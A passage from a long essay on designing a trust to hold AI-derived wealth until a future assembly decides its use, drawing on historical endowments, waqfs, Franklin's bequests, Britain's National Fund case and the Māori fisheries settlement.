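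They also question the aim of viatopia. MacAskill's formal definition requires an expected value of at least half that of the best feasible future. Suppose a small group of well-meaning people could seize power with a 20% chance of reaching that threshold, while liberal institutions would certainly reach 45%. The coup is worth only 10% on average, but only it has any chance of meeting the definition. MacAskill presumably wouldn't recommend the coup, and his proposals include protections against coups. The example is still a useful warning for founders, who might accept a powerful board because it offers some chance of an excellent decision.

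Goldstein and Salib argue that the institutional question about lock-in comes before the technical one. Earlier work on how AI could preserve values indefinitely assumes a single institution with uncontested military and economic power. No such institution has ever existed, and elections, separated powers and individual rights all help prevent one from emerging. A trust with $1 trillion would have far less power than that. It could entrench itself and lock in the use of its own money, but by their standard this would not lock in the world's future.

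Proponents of this view reject the claim in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states funded by AI taxes would have little reason to represent their citizens. The claim draws on studies of oil states, and they point out that the typical Gulf state owns its oil. A government that taxes AI systems owned by its citizens still needs those citizens to pay. This reply is less reassuring for a trust, which would own its assets directly, as the oil state does.

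An adapted liberal plan might give AI shares to citizens, tax the returns and let elected legislatures decide how to use the revenue, without trustees or a special assembly. But today's voters could then spend most of the money before anyone had reflected. Goldstein and Salib say their case doesn't depend much on moral progress. They mostly measure success by how well people satisfy their existing preferences, and accept that locked-in values would be more worrying on other theories of welfare. Their argument will be less persuasive to someone who wants to wait because present preferences might be badly wrong.

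Goldstein and Salib's own programme also contains some deliberate lock-in. If AI systems could vote, anyone with enough computing power could create millions of loyal voters and win an election. Goldstein and Salib suggest limiting AI votes or AI reproduction, and say that many such rules would have to be constitutional, so that an ordinary majority couldn't change them.

### The Windfall Clause

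In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the Windfall Clause, an early attempt to settle how much AI wealth companies would share before anyone knew which of them would earn it. An AI company would make a binding promise to donate part of its profits above a very high threshold, such as 1% of the world's yearly output, which is now more than $1 trillion and several times what any company has earned in a year. If the threshold were $1.1 trillion and the rate above it 20%, a company with profits of $1.5 trillion would owe $80 billion.

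The proposal relied on companies being uncertain whether they would reach the threshold. A company with a small chance of reaching it gives up little by signing and may gain goodwill, whereas one that expects to reach it next year gives up a great deal. Alice and Bob lose this advantage once they know which of them is winning. But companies also have little reason to hurry while the windfall is distant, and they may put off signing until it has become expensive.

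No leading AI company appears to have signed such a clause, and the institute closed in 2024. The proposal was also much clearer about when companies would pay than about who would decide how to use the money. Even if the clause had been widely adopted, it would have needed an institution to hold the money.

### Devices for the deed

An end date guards against a trust that continues because nobody gets around to stopping it. Madison's worry about the approach of the date is easier to manage if the money leaves in stages. The trustees could sell a fifth of the shares in each of the last five years, which would also make it harder for investors to profit from one huge sale. The founders would also have to block ways around the end date. For example, many American states let certain trustees move assets into a new trust with different terms, a practice known as decanting, and trustees with that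 power could empty the old trust before it expired.

If the default is to release the money, the trustees cannot gain from deadlock, though under the agenda-setter model a default of releasing everything can leave them as powerful as a default of releasing nothing. Suppose the default in year 30 is an equal payment to everyone alive, about $450 each for 9.6 billion people. The trustees would no longer want a deadlock, but anyone who preferred the payments would. The founders could instead require the trustees to leave office if the assembly failed to decide, with a new board taking over for five years. The old board would then have a reason to help the assembly decide, and the money would still be there if it didn't.

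Separate funding keeps the assembly from depending on the trustees for staff, research and experts. An endowment of $2.5 billion, or 0.25% of the trust's starting assets, could pay out 4% a year. That would be $100 million, a tenth of the trustees' fees in year 1. The endowment should probably hold no AI shares, because otherwise the people advising the assembly on whether to have less AI would lose money if it chose less. A permanent staff might eventually want to protect its own jobs, so the endowment would need an end date too.

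Outside appointment stops trustees from choosing successors who agree with them. Suppose a board has nine members who serve single nine-year terms, with one leaving each year, and three outside bodies take turns choosing the replacement. An interest group that controlled one of these bodies would get three seats. It would need to control a second to get a majority, and filling five seats would still take at least seven years. The slow turnover protects the trust from a sudden takeover, but it also delays the removal of a bad board. The appointing bodies may also change a great deal in 30 years, or cease to exist.

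Several rival trusts can reduce constraint as well as capture, provided they hold different assets. Suppose a vote for less AI would halve the price of AI shares. If ten equal trusts all held only AI shares, the assembly would lose half of the total. If only two of them did, and the other eight held assets that the vote didn't affect, it would lose a tenth. Rivalry would also be more useful if somebody could move money between the trusts. For example, a citizens' panel could shift 5% every few years from the trust that had done least to keep the question open. The panel would find this much harder to measure than returns, but the trusts would have a reason to compete at it.

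The power to amend the terms guards against rules that turn out badly, but it is also the most dangerous of these devices if the wrong people hold it. The deed could divide this power so that the trustees could change the investment policy but only the assembly could change the purpose. Nobody could change the assembly's date or how it is chosen until it had met. To protect the money from one bad decision, a change of purpose might need the approval of two assemblies with different members, two years apart. States can manage with softer limits. For example, Norway limits withdrawals from its oil fund through a spending rule that parliament could drop. Jefferson's argument about repeal suggests that a power to amend can't replace an end date, because the people who benefit from the old terms can usually obstruct an amendment.

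These devices can also interfere with each other. Ten trusts need ten boards, which makes the outside appointments harder to supervise. If two assemblies must agree and fail to, a default that neither wanted could take effect.

### The safeguards are early institutions too

Each of these devices is a rule that the founders choose in year 1. If early institutions narrow later choices, an appointment rule or an endowment for the assembly will narrow them too, and people will adapt to either one as they adapt to an investment policy. By year 30 the three appointing bodies will have their own traditions and friends on the board. The assembly will inherit a default, a voting rule and a definition of its own membership from the founders.

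Madison answered a more general version of this problem by pointing out that majority rule itself depends on an earlier agreement, because a minority has no natural duty to accept what a majority decides. People born later never expressly agreed to it. Unless their consent could be inferred from their not objecting, every new generation would need a unanimous vote before it could decide anything. An assembly without inherited rules would therefore be no freer, and would probably be unable to act.

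This argument supports having some rules, but not any particular set of them. Choosing members by lottery favours different outcomes from electing them, and a requirement for two votes favours leaving things as they are. Still, the founders can compare how hard each rule would be to undo. An assembly could change its voting rule in an afternoon if the deed allowed, whereas one that inherited only data centres might need decades to turn them into anything else. Procedural rules usually leave more possible uses of the wealth open than rules about the uses themselves, as long as the assembly can change the procedures.

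The strongest case for design is therefore that good rules could make it much easier for the assembly to depart from what the founders and trustees expected, even if they couldn't eliminate the founders' influence. How much easier is unclear, because nobody has tried the full set of devices on a fund of this size, and people with a trillion dollars at stake would have 30 years to look for weaknesses in the rules.

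### Where the four views disagree

Christiano's plan depends on people being able to give an old fund a new purpose at a reasonable cost, and whether they can is partly a question of fact. North and Pierson would expect the change to be possible but slow and expensive. Writers who stress interests would expect a fund's purpose to change readily when that suits its managers and hardly at all otherwise. Supporters of design would expect the outcome to depend on who has the power to amend the fund's rules.

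The views also differ over whether holders give up money or power when they are due to. If trustees and governments have usually done so on schedule when only the law required it, then Michels is too pessimistic about this kind of body, as are Acemoglu and Robinson. If they have done so only under pressure from a rival, a court or an election, the founders would need to create that pressure in advance.

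AI management could change both answers. An AI manager might learn to run hospitals as quickly as it learned to value shares, and it needn't have a salary or career to protect. That would weaken two of the main reasons for expecting a fund to resist change. But it would also be very good at finding gaps in a deed, and it would be working for the trustees until year 30.

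## Can a fund be turned to new purposes? Evidence from endowments

Endowments are the longest record of people trying to give old wealth a new purpose. Donors have tied land and money to fixed purposes for more than a thousand years, and later generations have often wanted to use them differently. Most donors chose the final use at the start, which the example trust's founders wouldn't do, so endowments are harder to redirect than the trust would be. They still show what it takes to change a founding document after everyone who signed it has died.

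### Turgot and Mill

Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot, a French official who later ran the king's finances, wrote the article on foundations for the *Encyclopédie* in 1757. He argued that needs change in ways founders can't foresee. Europe was still full of leper houses, although leprosy had almost disappeared, and foundations created for the Crusades had outlasted them. He also doubted that good management would last, because founders can't pass on their enthusiasm to the people who run the foundation a century later.

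Turgot judged foundations only by their usefulness to the public. According to *Turgot, the Fondations and the question of social needs*, he objected that they kept capital out of productive investment and encouraged idleness. He concluded, 32 years before Jefferson, that governments could redirect old foundations or abolish them. He preferred associations funded by yearly subscriptions, since members could stop paying once the work was no longer useful. A trust full of AI shares would avoid his objection about idle capital but not his complaint about managers.

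John Stuart Mill defended the state's right to redirect endowments in *Corporation and Church Property* (1833). He thought a founder's wishes should count only for as long as a sensible person could foresee what would be useful. He also thought that people already living on an endowment, such as a clergyman who had planned his life around the income, should keep that income or receive compensation, but that their successors had no claim because nobody yet knew who they would be. This suggests a fairly cheap way to deal with the example trust's managers, since compensating them with a full year's fees would cost a tenth of 1% of the fund.

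By 1869 Mill wrote more favourably of endowments, arguing that they could support work that neither the market nor the majority would pay for. He still thought the state could revise them. The Spectator reviewed his article that April and expected his moderate position to do more than bolder proposals to help a bill reforming school endowments.

Critics of endowments weren't always neutral. *Perpetual Foundations* (2020), a blog post about the political philosopher Rob Reich's use of Mill, notes that attacks on perpetual endowments were already a common anti-Catholic theme by Mill's day. Governments that took over church endowments often wanted the money too.

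### Cy-près

A legislature can redirect some public money by an ordinary vote, as Alaska's can with the earnings of its oil fund. Changing a charitable trust's purpose usually takes a court or a regulator, and English law requires them to stay fairly close to what the donor wanted. This doctrine is called cy-près, from a Norman French phrase that judges took to mean "as near as possible".

In *Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Limited v H.M. Attorney General*, appeal judge Lewison (2023) gives a short history of the doctrine. At first, courts used it only when a charity's purpose failed at the outset, later became impossible, or did not use all the money. They could be strict about the new purpose. In 1873, a judge who had to find a new use for money meant to free people imprisoned for debt refused to spend it on a school for convicts' children, partly because the donors had shown no interest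 in education.

The court allowed more change in the Campden Charities case of 1881. In 1643 a donor had left money to buy land worth £10 a year, with half the income for the poor of Kensington and half for apprenticing poor boys. Kensington grew from a village into a wealthy part of London, and the income passed £2,000. The Charity Commissioners, who regulated charities, drew up a plan that added hospitals, pensions, scholarships and evening classes. Some parishioners objected that plenty of poor people could still be helped in the old way. The court approved the plan, and one judge remarked that people's ideas had changed as well as their practices. The change came 238 years after the gift, and the money still went mainly to poor people in Kensington.

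Parliament widened the doctrine in 1960, and in 2006 it told courts to take current social and economic circumstances into account. Under the Charities Act 2011, a court first asks whether the old purpose has failed. A purpose can fail because it is impossible or because it no longer provides a "suitable and effective" way to use the money. If it has failed, the court chooses another after considering the spirit of the original gift, the desirability of staying close to the old purpose, and the need for the new one to be suitable and effective today. None of the three automatically outranks the others. Lewison stresses that the court has to find an appropriate use for that particular gift, not the best possible use of the money.

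The requirement that a purpose must fail first could block a change that an assembly reaches through careful deliberation, because the trust's old purpose may still be workable. New knowledge may be a stronger ground for change. In a 1947 case that Lewison quotes, Lord Simonds said that if a purpose once thought beneficial turns out to be harmful, the trustees have a duty to ask for a new one. So a court might redirect a trust set up to promote AI if the evidence showed that more AI was doing harm, but it probably wouldn't do so because an assembly's values had changed.

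One reasonable argument for this caution is that fewer people would give if courts overrode donors whenever somebody had a better idea. The founders of the example trust can avoid most of the problem by writing the assembly's power to choose into the deed. But if the deed limits the assembly to charitable purposes, cy-près can't remove that limit, because the doctrine can only replace one charitable purpose with another.

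### The waqf

The waqf, the Islamic form of endowment, had stricter rules. An owner gave up property, usually land or buildings, and dedicated its income forever to a purpose such as a school, a fountain or a soup kitchen. The founder's deed often also fixed the number of staff and their pay. A caretaker, or mutawalli, ran the waqf under a judge's supervision, and jurists treated the founder's conditions as almost equal to sacred law. Founders could reserve the power to change the terms, but if they didn't, nobody had that power after they died.

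Some waqfs have lasted for centuries. In the 1550s Hurrem Sultan, the wife of the Ottoman ruler Suleiman, endowed a soup kitchen in Jerusalem with the income of more than 20 villages, and it still serves meals. Others outlived their usefulness. The economist Timur Kuran, in *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law* (2001), argues that the waqf supplied public services well at first but couldn't adapt as economies changed. If a founder had endowed an inn on a caravan route, the endowment's income had to keep supporting the inn even after trade moved to the sea.

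People found ways around the deeds. A judge could approve swapping one property for another of equal value. Under Ottoman rule, founders began to endow cash, which caretakers lent at interest, although some jurists thought this broke religious law. Another method was a lease with two kinds of payment. Suppose a fire destroys a waqf's shops, and rebuilding would cost 1,000 gold coins. The caretaker has no money and may not sell. A tenant pays 900 coins upfront and then 5 every year, and may leave the lease to his children. The waqf still owns the shops, but most of their value now belongs to the tenant's family.

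This is close to what Mahoney and Thelen call conversion, because the deed stayed the same while the property came to serve someone else's purposes. Similarly, trustees of the example trust who are forbidden to sell its AI shares could sell the right to the next century of dividends and votes. The assembly would then inherit shares that pay it nothing.

These workarounds usually needed only a caretaker and a willing judge, who might expect a fee, and the caretaker kept his position. Larger changes came from rulers. In 1826 Sultan Mahmud II began bringing the great Ottoman waqfs under a government ministry, and in 1952 Egypt abolished family waqfs. Caretakers lost control of these endowments, some of which were centuries old. The deeds had been much better at stopping beneficiaries from redirecting the property than at stopping governments.

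Kuran makes a more ambitious argument in *Legal Roots of Authoritarian Rule in the Middle East* (2016), that the waqf weakened people's capacity to govern themselves. Beneficiaries didn't choose the caretaker and couldn't vote to change what the waqf did. Separate waqfs could not easily pool their money or form a political coalition. European towns, guilds and universities, by contrast, were often corporations whose members elected officers and revised their own rules. Over centuries, this gave their members much more practice in arguing about shared resources than people who depended on waqfs had.

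If Kuran is right, the example trust has a problem that a better amendment clause wouldn't solve. The public would spend 30 years as beneficiaries with nothing to decide, and then have to make an enormous decision together. The assembly might have full legal power to make that decision but very little experience with decisions of that kind.

Historians of particular waqfs have found more flexibility and more public involvement than Kuran's account suggests. Miriam Hoexter studied a foundation in Ottoman Algiers that managed many donors' endowments for the poor of Mecca and Medina. Its administrators ran these endowments under one organization and adjusted it over roughly two centuries. Hoexter also argued that waqfs helped create a public sphere in which scholars, townspeople and rulers dealt with each other about common needs.

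Cause and effect are hard to separate here as well. Wealthy people founded waqfs partly because rulers were less likely to confiscate property dedicated to God, so authoritarian rule may have encouraged waqfs rather than the other way round. England also had many perpetual endowments whose beneficiaries had no vote, and it still developed a strong parliament. The economic half of Kuran's argument is better supported, since people wouldn't have needed such elaborate leases if changing a deed had been easy. The danger he describes in his civic argument is plausible, but there is no good way to measure how much of the region's political history it explains.

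### Franklin's two hundred years

Benjamin Franklin tried something much closer to the accumulation plan. In a 1789 codicil to his will, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. The cities were to lend the money at 5% to young married craftsmen who had finished their apprenticeships. Franklin expected each fund to reach £131,000 after 100 years. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend the remaining £31,000 for another century.

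The second payout would be about £4 million in each place. He left roughly a quarter of it to the city and three-quarters to the state, "not presuming to carry my views farther". He fixed the date and chose who would decide, but did not specify how the money should be used.

The loans worked less well as the nineteenth century went on. Apprenticeship declined, so fewer craftsmen qualified, and some borrowers didn't repay. Boston's managers put much of the money with an insurance company instead. After a century, Boston's fund had about $390,000 and Philadelphia's about $90,000. Each had started with the equivalent of roughly $4,400. Boston's had earned about 4.6% a year and Philadelphia's about 3.1%, which was enough of a difference to make Boston's fund more than four times as large.

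The first payout was also slower than Franklin had planned. He had put Boston's fund under the town's selectmen and the ministers of three churches, but Boston had become a city in 1822 and no longer had selectmen. People argued over who should replace them and what to build, and the courts had to decide who controlled the fund. The city eventually chose a technical school, which opened in 1908, 17 years after the money fell due. Philadelphia put its share into a science museum, the Franklin Institute, which moved into its new building in the 1930s. Franklin's heirs had sued for the Philadelphia money and lost.

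The funds' second century ended in 1990 in Philadelphia, where the fund held about $2 million, and in 1991 in Boston, where it held about $4.5 million. Franklin had forecast about $18 million for each, at the exchange rate of his day. Philadelphia's mayor first suggested spending the city's portion on a festival. After people objected, the city consulted historians and settled on scholarships for students learning trades. Pennsylvania's legislature divided the state's portion between the Franklin Institute and community foundations.

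Boston's decision was more contested. The foundation that managed the fund also ran a technical school, which wanted the money. In 1958 the Massachusetts legislature tried to end the trust early and give its money to the school, but the state's highest court held that the fund had to run its full term. After more litigation in the 1990s, the school got the money. This left the money with the institution that already managed it, though training young workers is also close to what Franklin cared about.

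Franklin's bequests are good evidence for the designers' view. His end date held even though a legislature wanted to spend the money sooner, and elected bodies made the final choice in Philadelphia within a few years. But the sums were small, so few people had much reason to fight over them. His instructions for managing the money in the meantime failed long before the end date. This suggests that the rules for holding the money may need more room for change than the rules for releasing it.

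### The National Fund

Britain's National Fund had a fixed purpose, paying off the national debt, but no deadline. Gaspard Farrer, a retired partner in Barings bank, gave £500,000 to start it in 1927. The First World War had raised the debt from about £0.6 billion to more than £7 billion. Farrer chose a fund over handing the money over at once because he hoped that its growth would persuade other rich people to add to it. The deed, signed in January 1928, required Barings to reinvest the income until the fund could pay off the entire debt, either alone or with other money.

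Zacaroli (2020), the High Court judge in *Attorney General v Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Ltd & Ors*, describes the fund's origins. Parliament had to exempt such trusts from the usual limits on accumulating income. Some people worried that private trustees with so much money would distort the markets, and there was discussion of capping the waiting period, perhaps at 100 years. Parliament left the period unlimited because a cap might discourage donors, but the Treasury could refuse any gift whose terms it disliked.

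The trustees invested fairly well. The fund grew from £536,384 in 1928 to £512.2 million in July 2020, or about 7.7% a year if later donations count as growth. At that pace it would have matched the original debt of £7.6 billion in the 2050s, but by then the debt had risen to £2,004 billion. The fund had grown from 0.007% of the debt to 0.026%, and if that percentage had kept growing at the same annual rate, the fund would have needed about another 600 years to match the debt.

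Few people had followed Farrer's example. Lord Dalziel, who died in 1935, left more than £400,000, and a branch of a veterans' charity in Southwold sent just under £3, but nobody had given anything since the 1980s. The trustees could release part of the money early in a national emergency, but they had to keep a substantial part until repaying the whole debt became feasible. So the fund kept growing while its purpose became less achievable.

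*Attorney General v Zedra Fiduciary Services Ltd*, a note from the barristers' chambers Serle Court, records that the trusteeship passed from Barings to Barclays after Barings collapsed, and to Zedra when Barclays sold its trust business. The trustee's fee had been a percentage of the fund's value since 1986.

In 2018 the Attorney General, who represents the public interest in charities, asked the High Court to let the fund pay off part of the debt immediately. Descendants of the donors' families argued that the trust was invalid and the money should return to the estates. They also suggested that Farrer had wanted to give his old bank a huge pool of tax-free money to manage, a claim Zacaroli dismissed as speculation.

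Zedra defended the trust's validity but disputed the court's power to redirect it. Under the 1927 law, no "person" could require a transfer except as the deed provided, and Zedra argued that the court counted as a person. It also argued that a chance of success that expert witnesses called "vanishingly small" was not the same as impossibility. It suggested that the Attorney General could instead go through the Charity Commission and a government minister. Zacaroli rejected both arguments against the court's power. He held that Farrer had given the money to charity unconditionally, so his family had no claim, and that his purpose had become impossible in practice. But he wouldn't choose a new purpose until he had heard the alternatives.

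The economist Martin Ellison, one of those experts, doesn't think arithmetic alone made the aim impracticable. *The Curious Case of the National Fund* (Ellison, 2024) emphasises changing attitudes to public debt. In the 1920s the government was committed to repaying the debt, while later governments were content to let it grow. If Ellison is right, a change in values did help to unlock the fund, but only by making the old purpose unattainable.

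At the second hearing, the court compared two plans. The Attorney General wanted to replace the clause on timing with an immediate date and leave the purpose nearly as it was. Zedra wanted to move the money to a new company that could spend it on any charitable purpose in the United Kingdom and keep the capital indefinitely. The company would have an advisory board of six to twelve members. Zedra's expert favoured a body that would make grants and loans through other charities.

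Zacaroli (2022) acknowledged in *HM Attorney General v Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Ltd* that the Attorney General's plan to put the fund towards the national debt would achieve very little. It might save £5.6 million a year in interest, enough to raise spending on each primary school pupil by £1.19. The government was then borrowing about £600 million, the value of the entire fund, every 29 hours. Zacaroli had some sympathy with the argument that other charities could do more good with the money. But the spirit of the gift and closeness to the old purpose both favoured reducing the debt, and he didn't think this argument outweighed them.

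Zedra had also argued that Farrer wanted to benefit future generations ahead of his own, so the money should continue to do so. Zacaroli disagreed about Farrer's intentions, and added that almost a century had passed, so the future had arrived. The example trust's managers could make Zedra's argument in year 30, since there will always be later generations. A court that reasoned as Zacaroli did would give it little weight, which would help an assembly that wants to spend the money.

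Zedra then asked whether it could use the fund's money to appeal. The Attorney General argued that the company had a conflict of interest, because it earned substantial fees from the fund and would benefit indirectly from its own plan. Zacaroli (2023), in *H.M. Attorney General v Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Limited*, said he didn't need to decide whether there was a conflict, and accepted that Zedra and its advisers were acting properly. He let Zedra appeal at the fund's expense, but capped one part of the cost. Zedra had already spent more than £180,000 on work related to the appeal. Its plan would have let a fund continue, though not necessarily with Zedra in charge, whereas the Attorney General's plan would end it. A trustee could honestly prefer Zedra's plan for the good it would do, and we can't tell from the court's record how much the fees mattered.

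The Court of Appeal rejected the appeal in November 2023. Lewison doubted parts of Zacaroli's reasoning and said Zedra's view of effectiveness would have much to commend it if the question were abstract. Sanderson and colleagues think the decision was justified but exposes flaws in reforms meant to make cy-près more flexible. Their criticism seems fair, since after almost a century, two hearings and an appeal, the courts had changed when the money could be spent but had barely widened its permitted uses.

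Payment took longer still, and the whole process lasted about eight years from the Attorney General's application. The Charity Commission's *Financial history THE NATIONAL FUND* shows spending of £616.2 million in the period to September 2024, presumably the transfer to the state. Protothema, a Greek news site, reported that officials used part of the donation to cancel about £22 million of government bonds in July 2025. They planned to cancel another £607.4 million in January 2026, according to GB News' *UK turns to 100-year-old fund to pay off £607million of national debt* (2025).

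### How typical these cases are

The delays depended heavily on who had the right to start a change.

| Case | How long redirection took | Who decided | Would the holder have stayed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waqfs | Years for a workaround, often centuries for a change of purpose | Judges for single properties, rulers and legislatures for large groups | Yes under most workarounds, no when the state took control |
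| Franklin's fund in Boston | 17 years after the first due date, a few years after the second | City officials, the legislature and the courts | Yes, because the fund's managers also ran the school |
| Franklin's fund in Philadelphia | Decades after the first due date, a few years after the second | City and state officials | No, the money went to scholarships and other institutions |
| National Fund | 90 years before the application, then about 8 | The High Court, at the Attorney General's request | A fund would have continued under a new company |

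These cases could mislead the founders of a trust because the endowments lasted long enough for people to argue about their purposes, and many endowments don't. *How Five Centuries of Educational Philanthropy Disappeared in the French Revolution* (2017) concerns school endowments that donors had generally meant to be perpetual. Henry VIII had earlier seized the property of England's monasteries. Bad investments, theft and inflation destroy other funds without leaving much of a record. Looking only at the survivors therefore makes endowments seem safer from seizure and theft than they are.

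Court cases probably create the opposite bias, making endowments look more rigid than they are. Suppose donors set up 1,000 endowments in the same year. Over the next century, 700 are spent, lost or seized. Of the other 300, trustees or a regulator change the purposes of 150 easily, 130 never need to change, and 20 end up in long lawsuits. Someone who reads only law reports will see those 20 and may conclude that redirection usually takes a decade. In England, the Charity Commission can approve a new purpose without a court hearing, and many charities can make smaller changes themselves.

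The lawsuits aren't even a representative sample of disagreements. The economists George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that people tend to settle when the likely result is clear, so close cases are overrepresented among those that reach judgment. Much of the evidence on waqfs has a similar weakness, because historians rely on judges' registers, and a caretaker who quietly ignored a deed had no reason to report it.

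A trillion-dollar trust would be much less likely to settle its disagreements quietly. Governments, AI companies and the trustees would all have enough at stake to pay for years of litigation, so the slow, contested cases may be a better guide to the trust's future than ordinary endowments are.

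## Do holders hand over the decision? Evidence from settlements and oil funds

The example trust's job is to hold wealth until people decide how to use it, and a few public bodies have come closer to doing this than most endowments have. In New Zealand, a commission spent 12 years holding fishing assets for the indigenous Māori while they argued about how to divide them. Alaska and Norway invested oil money and left much of the decision about its use to later politicians. The US Congress settled Native land claims in Alaska through companies whose shares nobody could sell for 20 years.

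If the institutions that hold wealth tend to steer decisions about its use, we would expect their managers to delay handing it over, keep part of it, or arrange the choice so that the managers benefit whatever people prefer. Delay is the weakest evidence of steering, because people who disagree can take a long time to decide even when managers do nothing to slow them down.

### The Māori fisheries settlement

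In the Treaty of Waitangi (1840), the British Crown promised Māori undisturbed possession of their fisheries. In 1986 New Zealand introduced fishing quota, tradeable rights to a share of each year's catch, and Māori won court orders against extending the system. The preamble to New Zealand's *Māori Fisheries Act 2004* describes what followed. In 1989 Parliament promised a new Maori Fisheries Commission 10% of the existing quota or its value in cash. A deed of settlement in September 1992 added 20% of the quota for any species brought into the system later, plus NZ$150 million that helped buy half of Sealord, a large fishing company. In exchange, Māori accepted the deed as a final settlement of all their claims to commercial fishing rights.

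The commission then had to work out how to share the assets it held. Māori couldn't get their old claims back if they disliked the result, so they depended on the commission much as the example trust's beneficiaries would depend on the trustees. The question was narrower, though, because it was mostly about who should receive the assets, and the recipients would then decide what to do with them.

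The assets grew in the meantime. Scoop's *Fisheries Commission Annual Report 2001/02*, a summary on a New Zealand news site that carries press releases, puts net assets at $475.9 million, up from $457.0 million a year earlier. The commission reported average after-tax growth of 6.1% a year, or more than 10.1% counting the benefit to tribes that leased its quota at a discount. Estimates of the assets' value differed. The commission estimated over $500 million in 2001, but the Māori affairs minister gave a figure of about $900 million in Scoop's *Fisheries Allocation Discussion Document Welcomed*.

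Scoop's *Millions Of Dollars Of Maori Wealth Destroyed* reports that a coalition of tribes that wanted the assets quickly cited an economic consultancy's report that the delay was destroying Māori wealth. The coalition had an obvious reason to stress the losses from waiting. But the commission's growth figures don't disprove its claim, because a fund can grow steadily and still earn less than its owners would have made by running the assets themselves.

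### Coastline or population

The tribes, or iwi, disagreed about the formula. Under one principle, authority over land carries authority over the sea beside it, which favoured tribes with long coastlines. Scoop's *Treaty Tribes*, a statement by one side in the dispute, says that tribes on the east coasts of both islands tended to prefer a formula based on coastline, while large tribes in the north of the North Island tended to prefer one based on population.

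The commission proposed a compromise in 2002. Scoop reported that it would divide all the inshore quota, worth $158.47 million, by coastline, and the deepwater quota, worth $132.51 million, 75% by population and 25% by coastline. The table shows how much this mattered for two hypothetical tribes. It treats each tribe's coastline as a single national share, although the commission's successor had to calculate the share separately for each fish stock.

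| Formula | Tribe with 10% of the people and 2% of the coast | Tribe with 2% of the people and 10% of the coast |
|---|---|---|
| Everything by population | $29.1 million | $5.8 million |
| Everything by coastline | $5.8 million | $29.1 million |
| The 2002 compromise | $13.8 million | $21.1 million |

Each tribe could gain or lose about $23 million depending on the formula, so the tribes had good reason to argue for a decade even if the commission did nothing to prolong the dispute. *Allocation*, by the commission's successor, Te Ohu Kaimoana, attributes the 12 years to these disagreements and to lawsuits from groups that weren't traditional tribes. This is probably mostly right, though the successor isn't a neutral source.

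### Who counted as a beneficiary

Many Māori had moved to the cities and lost touch with their iwi (tribes). Urban Māori organizations argued that these people would get little or nothing if the assets went only to iwi. In *Can a Voluntary Organisation be a Treaty Partner?*, the anthropologist Hal Levine describes how such organizations had replaced the iwi as the centre of some people's social and cultural life.

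In April 1996 the Court of Appeal held that any scheme had to include a fair and separately administered provision for urban Māori. Māori Law Review's *May 1996 Contents* (1996) predicted that the commission would have to rethink its whole approach. But the Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's highest court, set the ruling aside in January 1997. According to Māori Law Review's *December-January 1997 Contents* (1997), it found that the Court of Appeal had answered a question nobody had properly put to the parties. It sent two questions back to the High Court: whether the law required the commission to allocate these assets solely to iwi and, if so, whether "iwi" meant only traditional tribes.

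The High Court answered yes to both questions in August 1998 (Māori Law Review, *August 1998 Contents*, 1998). The judge had figures showing that 81% of the 579,714 people who identified as Māori lived in urban areas. About 145,000 people, a quarter of the total, either didn't know their iwi or chose not to affiliate with one. He thought iwi could still set up ways to reach these people, and said that any scheme had to give them access to the benefits. A tribunal that investigates treaty breaches had just found that one urban trust had a status at least equal to that of an iwi, but its report came out after the hearing and the parties couldn't agree to let the court consider it.

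The court relied heavily on a decision from July 1992, two months before the deed, when the commission's annual meeting resolved to seek authority to allocate the assets to iwi. Parliament then wrote the meeting's resolutions into law. Six years later, the judge had to decide what the people at that meeting had meant by "iwi". This is close to what Pierson would expect, because an early choice of words shaped what later, better-informed people were allowed to do.

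The history could also have supported a choice other than iwi. The court found that smaller kin groups called hapū had held most of the fishing rights in 1840, and the commission admitted that it preferred iwi for practical reasons. For most of the period since 1840, people had known of about 40 iwi names, but the 1996 census listed 90. The judge didn't attribute the increase to the settlement, and government policy had favoured iwi since the 1980s. Still, a fund that pays one kind of group gives people a reason to organize as that kind. By the time the assembly in the example trust meets, some of the groups asking for money may have formed because the deed mentioned their kind of group.

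The Privy Council upheld the High Court's reading in July 2001. The Manukau Urban Maori Authority had brought the appeal, and the tribes' coalition supported the commission in opposing it, according to Scoop's *Privy Council Victory For Treaty Tribes Coalition*.

### How far the commission shaped the result

The commission argued in court for its own view of what the result should be. Its chief executive, Hapi, wrote in *Statement From Te Ohu Kai Moana CEO* that the commission had always been confident of the interpretation that won. The commission also had to lease out quota each year during the dispute. According to the *Māori Law Review*, some litigants complained that Ngāi Tahu, a tribe with a long coastline, had already benefited unduly from these leases. The Court of Appeal said only that any scheme should take past inequities into account. Even so, the leases show how hard it is to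 hold a working asset without favouring anybody, because leasing nothing would have earned the commission less and favoured whoever did best from waiting.

The commission's control over the proposal probably mattered more. In 2001 it published options ranging from giving everything to iwi organizations to keeping everything in one central fund that would pay yearly dividends. After more than 200 submissions, it replaced the options with a single model and asked iwi to agree that the model should go to the minister. Its chairman, Shane Jones, said nobody would have the luxury of standing firm. When the commission released a revised version in 2003, Scoop carried its warning that "the entire creation could unravel" if anyone undid one stitch.

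This resembles the agenda-setter model. After a decade of lawsuits, rejecting the 2002 model would have meant more delay, so iwi had reason to accept it even though they would have liked to amend it. The iwi that supported sending it to the minister made up 93.1% of all iwi and represented 96.7% of Māori affiliated to an iwi. The second percentage excludes the roughly 145,000 people who had no iwi or chose none, though the commission said urban organizations had also indicated support.

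The 2003 version gave about half the assets to iwi and kept the rest under central management. Jones justified the central share by citing the commission's duty to benefit all Māori, including those iwi might not reach. This explanation is reasonable, but the central share also kept a substantial organization in place. A commission concerned mainly with its own survival could have pressed for the fully central fund, one of its published options, but it may have judged that iwi would never accept this and that half was the most it could keep. The public record doesn't show whether duty or self-preservation better explains the choice.

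The commission was also under pressure to finish. A minister had appointed the commissioners and given them a deadline, courts could review what they did, and both the minister and Parliament had to approve the scheme. Scoop's *Maori fisheries allocation model accepted* reports that the fisheries minister accepted the model as fair and workable. Parliament passed it into law in September 2004.

Webster (2002), in *Maori Retribalization and Treaty Rights to the New Zealand Fisheries*, is more critical. He argues that an increasingly wealthy and influential Māori elite was widening class differences among Māori, while talk of tradition obscured this. If he is right, some people benefited from the settlement. Showing capture would also require evidence that they steered the allocation for their own gain, and the rival allocation formulas suggest that the leaders of different tribes wanted very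 different things.

### What stayed in central bodies

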